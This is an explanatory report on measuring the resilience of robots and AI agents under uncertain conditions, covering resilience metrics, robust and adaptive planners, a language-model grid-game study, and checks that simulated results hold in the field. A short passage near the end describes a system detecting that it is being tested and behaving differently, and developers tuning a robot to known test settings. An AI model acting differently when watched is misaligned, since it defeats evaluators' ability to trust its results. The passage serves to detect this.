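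McPhail and colleagues split the calculation of each measure into three choices to explain why measures disagree. The analyst chooses what to record for each condition (the performance itself, the regret, or whether the system met a threshold), which conditions to count, and how to combine the recorded values. Worst-case success and maximum regret each use a single condition, but the first records performance and the second records regret, so they can favour different systems. If a soil survey raises the bottom of the declared range from 0.6 to 0.8, worst-case success still favours route B, by 0.72 to 0.64, but maximum regret now favours route A, by 0.08 to 0.18. Worst-case success suits a tester who must guarantee a minimum number of deliveries, while maximum regret suits one who wants to stay close to the best possible result whatever the ground conditions.

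### When conditions change during a trial

To measure recovery, the tester has to change something while the robot is working and record its performance over time. Gorman and Payne describe three features of the resulting curve: how much capability the robot loses, how fast it regains it, and how much it regains in the end. They also count prevention as part of resilience. The tester measures prevention by how often disturbances cause any loss.

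Suppose a wheeled robot and a tracked robot each deliver ten crates an hour until heavy rain starts at the end of the second hour:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 63 |
| Tracked | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 63 |

The depth of the loss is six crates an hour for the wheeled robot and three for the tracked one. If eight crates an hour is acceptable, the wheeled robot spends three hours below that level and the tracked robot spends five. The area under the performance curve is the total number of crates delivered. Both robots deliver 63, which is 79% of what they would have delivered without the rain. Although the areas are equal, a field hospital that needs at least five crates every hour would run short with the wheeled robot but not with the tracked one.

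Neither robot gets back to ten crates an hour. If the tester defined recovery as a return to ten, she should record both times as "more than six hours". Leaving out such runs, or recording them as six hours, would make recovery look faster than it is. Averaging the curves from many runs can also mislead her. If half the robots are back to normal within an hour and the other half stay stuck, the average curve levels off at half speed, although no robot ever worked at that speed. Reporting the share of robots that had recovered by each hour would be clearer.

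A full recovery may also be impossible. Suppose θ falls from 0.95 to 0.6 in the two-route example. The best possible success probability then falls from 0.90 to 0.72, so no robot can get back to 0.90. Regret is a fairer measure because it compares the robot with the new best, 0.72. Suppose the robot described earlier, which switches permanently to route B after its first failure, hasn't failed before the storm. Its regret is 0.36 on the first mission afterwards, 0.13 on the second and 0.05 on the third. The total over all missions after the storm is 0.56 of a successful mission. A robot that stays on route A has a regret of 3.6 successful missions over the first ten alone.

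The metric a tester plots has to reflect correct results. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with financial services, warns that an AI system can be "continuously available and continuously wrong". Tests designed to detect outages would miss this because the service never stops. Similarly, a robot that leaves ten crates an hour at the wrong bridge has a perfect record if the tester counts only crates unloaded.

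Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021), in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, prefer to measure whether the mission succeeds rather than how well the components work. In one military simulation they describe, an attack cut the system's performance by 50% but had little effect on the mission. They admit that mission success may be even harder to define and measure.

They also point out that the area under the curve depends on both the system's resilience and the strength of the attack. If a system recovers fully from a short attack and later from a longer one, its second score is lower, even though the system hasn't changed. They suggest plotting performance against the attacker's total effort instead of time. With rain there is no attacker's effort to measure, but a tester can still put both robots through the same fall in θ at the same point in the mission, then repeat the comparison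 with larger falls.

### FAIREST

If a robot takes three hours to recover, engineers need to know which step caused the delay. The robot may have taken two hours to detect that its crossings were failing, or it may have detected the failures at once but chosen a poor response. SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), or FAIREST, from Virginia Tech, separates these steps. It is a method for planning resilience tests of systems that contain AI, and it grew out of an earlier framework for testing resilience to cyberattacks. It has nine elements across three phases: resilience planning, the system's response, and teamwork between people and AI.

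SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026) names eight things to test: degradation detection, root cause attribution, response, evaluation, operator confidence, operator readiness, execution assurance and retesting. For the supply robot, a tester might check whether it detects that more of its crossings are failing, whether it attributes the failures to the mud or a worn tyre, and whether its operator is ready to take over.

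The team demonstrated the method on a simulated group of agents that had to cross a minefield when visibility dropped. The agents met fewer mines with the FAIREST strategy than with the degraded model, but the 2026 account doesn't give the number of mines, and the degraded model is easy to beat. A comparison with a simple response, such as slowing down in fog, would better test whether the framework's extra steps are worthwhile. The team also leaves the choice of threshold values to future work, so FAIREST can help a tester decide what to measure but not yet what counts as a pass.

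### Metrics for household robots

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* gives formulas for measuring resilience. It compares ten ways of controlling a simulated household robot on 400 tasks, such as fetching and moving objects. Most of the ten use a language model to plan the robot's actions. The researchers disturbed the tasks, for example by changing the state of objects or rewording the instructions, and computed three measures.

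Rebound measures how much extra effort and risk recovery involves. The program finds the step at which a run departs from normal progress and the step at which it returns. At each step in between, it compares the robot's planning effort, physical effort and risk with those in undisturbed runs at a similar stage, and counts only the excess. It adds up the excess over time and divides the total by the amount of work that remained when the run departed from normal progress.

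To measure stability, written β, the program calculates how erratic the robot's progress is with and without a disturbance, then divides the change by the size of the disturbance. β is the largest such ratio, so a lower β means greater stability.

Graceful extensibility concerns how performance declines as stress increases. The researchers run tasks at stress levels λ between 0 and 1 and compare progress, task completion, recovery cost, stability and safety violations against minimum standards. The stress capacity, λ*, is the highest stress level at which the combined result is acceptable.

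Disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. The control methods differed widely:

| Method | Recovery cost | β | Stress capacity λ* | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 | 38.5% |
| CoPAL | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 | 55.8% |
| AgentEvolver | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 | 48.8% |
| SayCan | 38.5 | 0.283 | 0.78 | 57.0% |
| InnerMono | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 | 49.5% |
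| Reflexion | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 | 56.3% |

CoPAL and Reflexion succeed about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost is almost five times as high. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost but completes far fewer tasks than either. Recovery cost can be calculated only for runs that return to normal, so a robot that recovers only from easy problems can have a low recovery cost. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the share of runs that recovered.

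The researchers then used the measures to guide three sets of changes. Those aimed at recovery cut the recovery cost from 59 to 34 but lowered task completion from 0.89 to 0.82. Those aimed at performance under stress raised completion from 0.83 to 0.92 but also raised the recovery cost from 37 to 100. Those aimed at stability made the robot's replanning steadier from step to step, but β itself fell by only 0.2%, and completion fell from 0.90 to 0.75. All the experiments took place in one simulator, and a language model supplied some of the ratings of the robot's progress, so the figures also depend on the accuracy of those ratings.

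### One score or several

The study of household robots concludes that resilience should be reported as a profile of several measures instead of a single ranking. For example, the study's own measure of stress capacity, λ*, combines five standards in a way that can hide a failure.

For each standard, the program calculates a ratio that is below 1 when the robot falls short. It scores a single run by the lowest ratio, so missing one standard is enough to fail. For a family of tasks, it averages the lowest few ratios, which the researchers prefer because it is less rigid. For example, a robot that commits twice the permitted safety violations has a safety ratio of 0.5, but if its next two lowest ratios are 1.3 and 1.5, the average of the three is 1.1 and the robot counts as acceptable.

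The formula for λ* also takes the highest acceptable stress level even if the robot fails at a lower one. The supply robot that gets stuck in thin mud at 4 to 6 mm of rain, but otherwise copes with up to 12 mm, would have a capacity of 12 mm. A tester can avoid this by using the highest level up to which every tested level is acceptable.

A simple average has the same weakness. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time across the whole range has the same average as one that succeeds 95% of the time in four fifths of it and 20% of the time in the rest.

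Defenders of single scores answer that people need them to make decisions. MITRE's *Cyber Resiliency Metrics, Measures of Effectiveness, and Scoring* (2021), from a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, says one reason to want a score is to compare a current or planned system with an ideal. It adds that such metrics can inform investment and design. Ligo and colleagues object that qualitative assessments don't allow an objective comparison between systems. They favour the area under the curve as a starting point, partly because it captures the combined effect of several attacks in one number.

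This is a fair reply, since a buyer who can afford only one robot has to rank them. If she picks a winner by looking at five separate measures, she still weighs them against each other, just without writing down the weights. But a ranking doesn't have to let good results make up for every weakness. The buyer can first reject any robot whose success rate falls below a minimum, such as 50%, at any setting, and then compare the rest by their average. This would exclude the robot with the 20% region, however well it did elsewhere.

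The minimum score across a sweep covers only the settings the tester tried. If an adaptive search finds a bad setting and repeated trials confirm it, the tester can include it in the minimum without estimating how often its conditions occur in use, which she would have to do for an average.

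## Do systems that plan for ambiguity do better in sweeps?

A planner can treat an unknown θ in four main ways. It can rely on one estimate, plan for the worst value, weigh the best value against the worst, or learn about θ as it acts. In the two-route example, where the robot knows only that θ lies between 0.6 and 0.95, each method gives the robot a different way to choose a route.

A planner with a single estimate of 0.9 expects route A to succeed 81% of the time and takes it. A worst-case planner, which uses the robust value iteration described earlier, takes route B. A planner that weighs the two extremes gives route A the score

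(1 − α) · 0.36 + α · 0.90,

where the designers choose α between 0 and 1. At 0 the planner counts only the worst case, and at 1 only the best. Route A beats route B's 0.72 when α is above about two thirds.

To learn about θ, the robot could first make 20 practice crossings near the depot, with a crew to pull it out when it gets stuck. Suppose it then takes route A if at least 17 of them succeed, and route B otherwise. The success probabilities are:

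| System | Route | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.8 | θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate, 0.9 | A | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Worst case | B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Weighted, α = 0.8 | A | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 20 practice crossings | A or B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The learning robot does well everywhere, but the table leaves out the practice it needs. That practice has to include crossing gullies. A robot that started on route B would never cross one, so it would never find out that route A was better.

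### Weighing optimism against pessimism

*Feeling Optimistic?* (Beard, Butts and Gu, 2023) describes a planner with an adjustable α for robots that can simulate only a few possible futures before they move. For each action, the planner runs a simulator, counts the outcomes, and puts an interval of fixed width around each outcome's observed share. If the robot gets across in 8 of 10 simulated crossings and gets stuck in the other 2, the intervals might be 0.7 to 0.9 for "across" and 0.1 to 0.3 for "stuck".

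It then converts the intervals into a belief function, which can give probability to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. Here, 0.7 goes to "across", 0.1 to "stuck", and the remaining 0.2 to "across or stuck". With more outcomes, the planner solves a set of linear equations to find the amounts.

Ten simulated crossings are too few to justify much confidence in such narrow intervals. The planner therefore estimates its confidence from the number of samples and scales the belief function down to match. If the confidence is 60%, the three amounts shrink to 0.42, 0.06 and 0.12. The other 0.40 goes to a group that contains every possible result, from worst to best. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected value of the action is then between 0.42 and 0.94, and an α of 0.5 gives it a score of 0.68. An action that the planner has hardly sampled gets a score close to α, so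 a high α makes the robot favour such actions.

Beard and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated sailing boat in a 40-by-40 grid with reefs along the edges. A broken rudder limited the boat's turns, and the wind in each cell had a 10% chance of shifting by 45 degrees. Because of these shifts, the boat was almost never in the same state twice, and the planner had at most one sample of any particular transition. They ran 500 trials with random starting points and goals, comparing their planner with UCT, a standard tree search that ignores ambiguity, and GBOP, a robust planner designed to raise the lower bound on its result. Each planner could draw 500 samples from the simulator.

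GBOP often got stuck in the reefs. UCT and the new planner with α at 0 avoided them almost completely, but the new planner earned much less reward at that setting. With moderate values of α, it earned up to about 10% more than UCT, but with α at 1 it took gambles that lowered its reward. The boat spent more time in the reefs as α rose, so the extra reward came with more risk of damage.

The two planners therefore had opposite safety records, although both were designed to be robust. Beard and colleagues suspect that GBOP's estimates contained too little information when each action had so many possible outcomes. A buyer would need trial results to tell whether a planner described as "robust" in a specification is safe.

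These trials varied the start and the goal but used one wind setting, so they weren't a sweep over θ. The ambiguity came from a shortage of samples, which a faster computer would reduce. More samples wouldn't help a boat whose simulator had the wrong wind. The 10% gain may also be somewhat too high, because it was measured using the values of α that did best in the same trials.

### Planning for one slip rate and meeting another

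Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, tested planners whose simulators were wrong. They adapted Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves from the current state and stores the results in a tree. The ordinary search values an action by averaging over the next states it has sampled. The robust version uses the lowest average under any distribution of next states within a set distance, called the robustness budget, of the sampled distribution.

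They tried three ways of measuring the distance. Under the usual definition of total variation, a budget of 0.5 lets half the probability move to the worst next state. Chi-squared distance measures each change in probability relative to how common the outcome was in the samples. Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the outcomes are.

One of the test problems was Frozen Lake, in which an agent has to cross a 4-by-4 grid of ice without falling into a hole. When the agent slips, a random move replaces the one it chose. Dam and colleagues gave each planner one slip probability to plan with and then tested it at several others. They used a budget of 0.5, 4,000 simulated sequences and 100 random seeds. Some of the success rates, in percent, were:

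| Planned slip | Actual slip | Standard search | Total variation | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 65 | 68 | 95 | 97 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 12 | 35 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 21 | 24 | 35 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 15 | 18 | 55 | 58 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 71 | 71 | 62 | 72 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 60 | 51 | 53 | 58 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 34 | 39 | 33 | 45 |

In the first four rows, the chi-squared and Wasserstein versions did far better than the standard search. This advantage mostly disappeared when the planners expected no slipping. At an actual slip rate of 0.4, all three robust versions did worse than the standard search, although Dam and colleagues write that every robust version outperforms it. If each seed gave one run, each figure has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Chance could then explain the nine-point losses but not the 32-point gain in the first row.

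Strangely, when the actual slip rate was 0.3, the standard search did worse the closer its assumed rate was to the correct one. It succeeded 71% of the time when it planned for no slipping, 41% when it planned for 0.1, 22% for 0.2, and only 10% for 0.3. A planner with the right θ should do at least as well as one with the wrong θ if it finds the best policy for the value it has, so this search evidently didn't find it. Perhaps 4,000 sequences are too few when every move has several possible results.

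Because 71% was achievable at that slip rate, the standard search with the correct value had a regret of at least about 0.6. The Wasserstein version fell from 72% to 32% in the same comparison, a regret of at least 0.4. Its lead over the standard search may therefore come mostly from coping better with too little searching, rather than from protection against a wrong θ.

A tester could separate the two explanations by increasing the number of simulated sequences until the matched results stop improving, and only then introducing a mismatch. Frozen Lake has just 16 squares, so she could also calculate the exact best policy for each slip rate and report each planner's regret.

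### The price of caution

In another of Dam and colleagues' test problems, a gambler starts with 5 units and wants to reach 10. He can bet any amount he has, and each bet wins with probability p. If he stakes everything at once, he succeeds with probability p. If he bets one unit at a time, he succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)⁵).

When p is 0.6, small bets succeed 88% of the time and the single large bet 60%. When p is 0.4, small bets succeed only 12% of the time and the large bet 40%. A planner that uses an estimate of 0.6 should therefore make small bets, while one that guards against 0.4 should stake everything on the large bet. If the estimate of 0.6 was right, guarding against 0.4 lowers the success rate by 28 percentage points.

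Dam and colleagues gave a Wasserstein planner a probability estimate of 0.6 and varied its robustness budget. With budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, it did better when the true probability was 0.6 or more, but its success rate dropped sharply at lower values. With budgets of 0.7 and 0.9, its results were more even. We would expect this pattern if a larger budget leads to larger bets, because the boldest bet is the best protection against bad odds in this game. Dam and colleagues instead say that the robust planners make smaller bets and so preserve their capital. That is hard to reconcile with the results, since smaller bets would make the success rate more sensitive to the true probability.

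Some of the performance that worst-case planning gives up can be recovered without making the worst case any worse. Abate and colleagues developed a method for choosing between policies with equal worst cases. They tested it on slippery grids, where the agent could move in each direction with either of two actions. One action slipped with a fixed probability, and the other with an unknown probability that was no higher. Both actions therefore had the same worst case, but the second might slip less often.

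When two actions tied, PRISM tended to keep whichever the model listed first. On a grid of 100 squares, it chose the better action in 90% of the squares when the model listed that action first and in 22% when the model listed it second. Abate and colleagues then ran value iteration again, assuming the best slip probability and allowing only the tied actions. This raised the share to 100% in every case. The extra run increased the computing time from about 49 to 54 seconds on a grid of 10,000 squares, and from about two to four seconds on the smallest grid.

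These figures count choices of action, not completed missions, but the choices could affect how long a mission takes. If the first action has a fixed slip probability of 0.4 and the second has an unknown one that turns out to be 0.1, a path of 20 moves takes 33 steps on average with the first action and 22 with the second. Two robots with the same guarantee could differ this much because someone entered their actions in a different order. A tester who compared only their worst cases would miss the difference, but would see it in a sweep over the slip probability.

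The method helps only when policies tie exactly in the worst case. If route B succeeded 37% of the time, the robot would choose it over route A, whose worst case is 36%, even though route A might succeed 90% of the time. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are nearly tied.

### Learning during the mission

Choi and Li (2025) combine worst-case planning with learning in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*. In their simulation, an uncrewed aircraft alternates between moving to a neighbouring location and using its sensors there. Each location has one of three types of threat, and the aircraft doesn't know which. It has four sensing actions, and the threat type determines how much each action reveals and how likely it is to expose the aircraft.

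The planner starts with all three types in its ambiguity set for every location and plans for the worst of them. After each observation, it updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule. It drops a type when its probability falls below one threshold and settles on a single type when its probability rises above another. As the set shrinks, the plan depends less on threats that aren't there.

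Choi and Li compared this adaptive planner with two others. The "nominal" planner updates the same probabilities but always acts as if the most probable type were correct. The "static robust" planner never drops a type. The first experiment had 12 locations, 2,000 steps and normally distributed observations. The second had less regular distributions and 3,000 steps. The averages over 100 runs were:

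| Experiment | Planner | Value of observations | Exposures | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Adaptive | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| First | Nominal | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| First | Static robust | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |
| Second | Adaptive | 7,335 | 77 | 4,417 |
| Second | Nominal | 8,415 | 109 | −154 |
| Second | Static robust | 3,210 | 88 | −1,998 |

The other two columns are easier to interpret than the total reward, which depends on the weights Choi and Li gave to exposure and to visiting neglected locations. The adaptive planner beat the static one on both. Its aircraft was even exposed less often, because each threat type has a sensing action that is both informative and fairly safe, but the aircraft can use it only once it knows the type. The static planner always used one action that was tolerable against all three types.

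The adaptive planner obtained 13% less observation value than the nominal planner in both experiments, but it had fewer exposures. The loss was about 4 units of value per avoided exposure in the first experiment and 34 in the second. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an exposure is.

In a third experiment, Choi and Li varied the shape and size of the network, and the adaptive planner again earned the highest total reward. The time it needed to identify every threat grew roughly in proportion to the number of locations.

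The study's theory is general, but the unknown in its experiments affected only sensing. The probabilities of moving between locations were the same for every threat type, and an exposure lowered the reward without stopping the aircraft, so a learner could make early mistakes and keep learning. An early mistake could end the supply robot's learning, because its unknown is the chance of getting stuck, and a stuck robot collects no more data.

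The adaptive planner was also able to learn from its safest action. It starts with the same ambiguity set as the static planner, so it makes the same first choice. Its set can shrink only if it learns something about the threat from that choice. The supply robot would learn nothing about the threat on route B, so its set would never shrink.

A set that only shrinks also cannot adapt if the true value changes to one it has dropped. Suppose the supply robot considers three values of θ equally likely at first, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, and drops any value whose probability falls below 1%. After 27 consecutive successful practice crossings, only 0.95 is left, and the robot switches to route A. If a storm then lowers θ to 0.6, the robot will keep taking route A and succeed 36% of the time. Choi and Li's guarantee holds only while the true type is still in the set for every location. In their experiments,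 the true type was always one of the three on the list and never changed. Changing a threat in the middle of a run would be an obvious next trial.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model has no explicit θ or ambiguity set. It receives a text description of its situation and replies with an action, so a tester can find out how it handles unknown conditions only by running it. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested five models this way in a grid game.

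The agent had to collect three key fragments and leave through a door before it ran out of steps. It saw a 5-by-5 window around itself, along with its energy, its recent actions and a log of slips and other events. It could spend energy to see further or reveal hidden squares. In each game, the researchers drew the chance of misreading a square from between 0 and 20% and the chance that a move would fail from between 0 and 10%. The game's conditions changed every 25 steps, for example so that actions became less reliable, and the agent was moved to another square every 50 steps. Every 100 steps, the agent itself changed, so that its moves might fail more often or its sensors might use more energy.

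Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran 50 games on each of three grid sizes. The success rates, with the average number of steps in successful games in brackets, were:

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35) | 40% (51) | 26% (85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23) | 22% (32) | 30% (42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43) | 28% (37) | 38% (73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (31) | 42% (55) | 32% (53) |
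| Qwen3-235B | 2% (110) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3, which ran without a reasoning mode, was clearly the weakest. The order of the other four is much less certain. With 50 games, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the top three models on the smallest grid are indistinguishable. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka note that the ranking changes with grid size. Chance alone could explain much of that change.

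The success rates are also weak evidence of how well the agents adapt to changes in themselves. Excluding Qwen3's single success, the successful games averaged between 23 and 85 steps, so most probably ended before the first such change at step 100. The agents also had little chance to learn the slip rate. Even at the highest initial rate, 10%, an agent that makes 40 moves sees only about four fail.

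Some of the losses may have been bad luck. By default, the game places only two key fragments on the map, so the agent has to get the third from a hidden square or from a special tile, which yields a fragment half the time if the agent has enough energy. Without the success rate of a good conventional planner on the same games, nobody can tell how many of the losses were avoidable.

The study dates from February 2026 and doesn't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. It tested no Claude models. Its success rates cover only five models in one game, so a tester who wants to use a newer model would have to run the games again.

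### What small grid worlds leave out

Planning for ambiguity often helped in these studies, but no single treatment of θ was best in all of them. Pure pessimism lost reward in both the sailing trials and the surveillance missions. Pure optimism, or full trust in one estimate, led to unnecessary gambles in the sailing trials and many more exposures in the surveillance missions. Intermediate settings and learning did better, but someone had to choose α, the robustness budget or the thresholds for dropping a threat type. A designer who chooses these values from the results of a sweep needs fresh trials to measure how well they work.

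There is less evidence that robust planning protects against a wrong θ than one would expect from the number of studies. Only Dam and colleagues varied the value used for planning and the actual value separately over a range, and their standard search did badly even with the correct value. Choi and Li provide the best support. Their adaptive planner did much better than the static one in both experiments, but only for an unknown that couldn't strand the aircraft.

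In the first four studies, the researchers wrote both the planner's model and the world in which they tested it. Even when the model's slip rate was wrong, its squares, moves and kind of slip were right. The trials therefore don't show how well these planners perform when they face problems that are missing from their models.

Slips in Frozen Lake are also independent of one another, so a plan that relies on retrying could do well there but badly in a gully where each failed attempt deepens the rut.

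Finally, some of the methods are practical only when there are few possible outcomes. Beard and colleagues' planner considers groups of outcomes, and each additional outcome doubles the number of groups. Beard and colleagues limited it to 12 outcomes per action, which gives about 4,000 groups. A wheeled robot can come to rest in any position and at any angle, so its engineers would have to merge these into a few categories before using the method. A sweep on a grid can't show how much performance that would lose.

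## Do results from a sweep hold in the field?

A sweep gives the tester a success rate for each setting she tried. To use these rates to predict how the robot will do in the field, she has to assume that conditions there match one of the settings and that the robot will respond to them as it did in the tests. If either assumption is wrong, the field results often show signs of it.

### When the parameters are wrong

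The valley's θ may lie outside the declared range. Suppose the robot succeeds in only 7 of its first 20 crossings there. Even if θ were 0.6, the bottom of the range, results this bad would have only about a 2% chance, so the tester should suspect that θ is lower. If her prior gives no weight to values below 0.6, her posterior won't either. It will concentrate near 0.6 instead, which is a warning sign, like the conflicts between prior and data described earlier.

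θ may also depend on the weather in a different way from the tester's formula. Suppose she uses the earlier logistic formula for flat ground, but the ground actually holds firm up to 8 mm of rain, with a success rate of 95%, and then collapses, with a success rate of 40%. After 100 crossings at each of four amounts of rain, the typical results would be:

| Rain | Successes predicted by the formula | Successes in the field |
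|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 89 | 95 |
| 6 mm | 85 | 95 |
| 8 mm | 79 | 95 |
| 10 mm | 71 | 40 |
| Total | 324 | 325 |

The totals are almost the same, so checking only the overall success rate would miss the problem. The problem appears at individual settings, where the robot does better than predicted in lighter rain and far worse in heavy rain. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends checking these prediction errors, called residuals, for bias when testers use a simplified model in place of a full simulation.

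The model may omit a variable that affects the result, such as tyre wear. The tester can check for this the same way she checks for differences between valleys. She runs ten sets of 20 crossings on the same slope in the same weather. If half of the sets have 19 or 20 successes and the other half have 12 or 13, the results vary about twice as much as they would by chance, so something else differs between the sets. To find it, she can compare the results with everything in the log, such as the date, the crew and the age of the tyres.

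This works only if the missing variable changed during the trials. If she fitted new tyres before every set, the results would not reflect tyre wear, and the robot's success rate could still fall after a month in the valley.

### When the test differs from the mission

A simulator may respond to θ differently from real ground. Suppose 80% of first attempts at a gully succeed both in the simulator and in the field. Second attempts also succeed 80% of the time in the simulator, but only 50% of the time in the field, because the wheels have dug a rut. A tester who compared only first attempts would find no difference. She needs to run the same conditions in both places and compare the results at several settings and several stages of the mission. The Department of Defense also advises comparing the spread of the results, not just their average.

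If the developers know the test settings, they may have tuned the robot to them. A tester who always uses 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 mm of rain can check for this by adding settings between these, which should be no harder. Suppose the robot succeeds in 190 of 200 trials at the usual settings but only 160 of 200 at the new ones. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, so the tester should suspect tuning. This check works only until the developers learn the new settings.

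A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The supply robot, for example, could recognise the range from its marker posts. Varying θ wouldn't expose this, because the posts are there whatever the state of the ground. The tester should instead remove the posts or change something else that shouldn't affect performance, or compare the trials with logs of ordinary missions on similar ground. If the success rate changes when the ground hasn't, the robot may be reacting to the test.

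### An independent evaluation of an adaptive robot

In *Machine Learning Meets Quantitative Planning* (2019), Jamshidi, Cámara and colleagues report an evaluation of a robot they designed to adapt to unexpected conditions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, evaluated the robot in Gazebo, a robot simulator. This wasn't a field trial, although the paper refers at one point to a "real-world system".

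The robot had to visit a series of locations in a building before its battery ran out. It didn't know its true power consumption, which depended on its configuration, such as its speed and which sensors were on. For each test, the evaluators drew the true power model at random from 100 artificial ones and limited the number of measurements available for learning it. During the mission, they could block a corridor or suddenly drain the battery. The robot could respond by changing its route or configuration, or by going to a charging station.

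Each test consisted of three runs of a mission, which together formed a triple:

| Run | Disturbance | How the robot responds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | None | Simple rule: go to the nearest charger when the battery is low |
| Baseline B | Blocked corridor or drained battery | The same simple rule |
| Challenge | Blocked corridor or drained battery | Plans with the learned power model, the map and the mission |

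Lincoln Laboratory ran over 280 triples, but only 120 were valid. A triple was invalid if the robot didn't finish in Baseline A, if it did finish in Baseline B, or if a software error or missing data prevented a judgement. The evaluators counted a valid triple as a pass if the adaptive robot completed every task, as degraded if it completed more tasks than in Baseline B but not all of them, and as a failure if it completed fewer.

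When corridors were blocked, about 18% of the results were degraded and 9% were failures. At most about 73% were passes, since the evaluators could also call a result inconclusive. They placed each obstacle on the route they expected the robot to choose and always left another route open.

The battery tests were harder to set up. A triple was invalid if the evaluators drained so much power that no robot could have recovered, or so little that the simple rule was enough. Most of the battery triples were invalid for reasons like these. The few valid ones were mostly passes, with a couple of failures.

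The pass rate doesn't measure how much adaptation improves on the simple rule, because the evaluators kept only triples in which the simple rule had failed. Suppose both methods complete 70% of disturbed missions at random. Among the triples in which the simple rule failed, the adaptive robot would still pass 70% of the time, even though it was no better. Luck probably mattered less in the obstacle tests, because a robot that keeps choosing a blocked corridor will keep failing. The evaluators could have checked how much luck mattered by repeating Baseline B on the valid missions.

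The triples in which the simple rule succeeded would also be useful to a buyer. They show how often a robot can do without adaptation and whether adaptation ever makes things worse on missions the simple rule can handle, neither of which the published verdicts cover.

The evaluation varied the values in the power model but apparently not its form. Both the artificial and the learned models add up the effects of individual settings and of their combinations. In their own experiments, Jamshidi and colleagues needed only 100 measurements to predict the artificial models' results with an error below 10%. A real battery that weakens with age might not fit this form, and the evaluation doesn't show how well the robot would perform in that case.

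### Combining simulation with a few field trials

Fidelity is how accurately a test represents the system and its environment. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should combine evidence from different levels of fidelity. In US defence programmes, contractors, developmental testers and operational testers run separate phases with different aims, which makes their results hard to integrate. Seif and colleagues want testers to use data from all these phases because AI systems can change during development and live trials alone rarely provide enough data to cover all operating conditions.

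In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends starting with large batches of cheap, simplified tests. Testers use the results to rule out conditions in which the system clearly succeeds or fails, and run the more accurate, expensive tests only on the rest. If the two kinds of test give different results, the cause is usually a flaw in the simplified model. The testers then fix the model, repeat the affected tests, and begin another cycle with more components or a wider range of conditions.

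As in any adaptive search, the tester should reserve a few field trials for conditions that look easy, in case the simulator leaves out a problem such as the thin mud described earlier.

In the two-route example, suppose the tester uses a simulator that follows the logistic formula for flat ground to find how much rain makes route B the better choice. In the simulator, θ falls to the break-even value of 0.849 at 5.9 mm of rain. She then runs 120 real crossings after 5 mm of rain. The success rate at that rainfall is 87% in the simulator, but the robot succeeds in only 96 of the real crossings, or 80%.

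If she assumes that the simulator's error in log-odds is the same for any amount of rain, she can shift the curve down until it passes through 80% at 5 mm. The shifted curve reaches 0.849 at 3.3 mm, so the robot should switch to route B in much lighter rain than the simulator predicted. The 3.3 mm estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 5.5 mm, but from the crossings alone she would have learned only the success rate at 5 mm.

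The correction depends on the simulator's curve having the right shape. If each millimetre of rain has half the effect it has in the simulator, the robot should switch at 1.6 mm. She would do better to split the crossings between two very different amounts of rain, such as 2 and 10 mm, and see whether the same shift fits both.

She also shouldn't pool simulated and real crossings as if they were equally informative. Suppose that on damp ground, 9,000 of 10,000 simulated crossings succeed, but only 32 of 40 real ones do. If she pools them, the real crossings hardly affect her estimate of θ, which is 0.90, and route A appears to succeed 81% of the time.

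But if the simulator's predictions for earlier sites were typically wrong by 6 or 7 percentage points, all 10,000 simulated crossings are worth only about 20 real ones. The combined estimate is then

(18 + 32) / (20 + 40) = 0.83,

which gives route A an expected success probability of 0.70, below route B's 0.72.

### What the 2025 defence guidebooks recommend

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can shift with a small change in the input, so testers can't easily generalise from particular results. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the beginning of development and combining physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking a system. Where it introduces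 machine learning, it uses "parameters" to mean the numbers inside a model, not unknown quantities in the environment.

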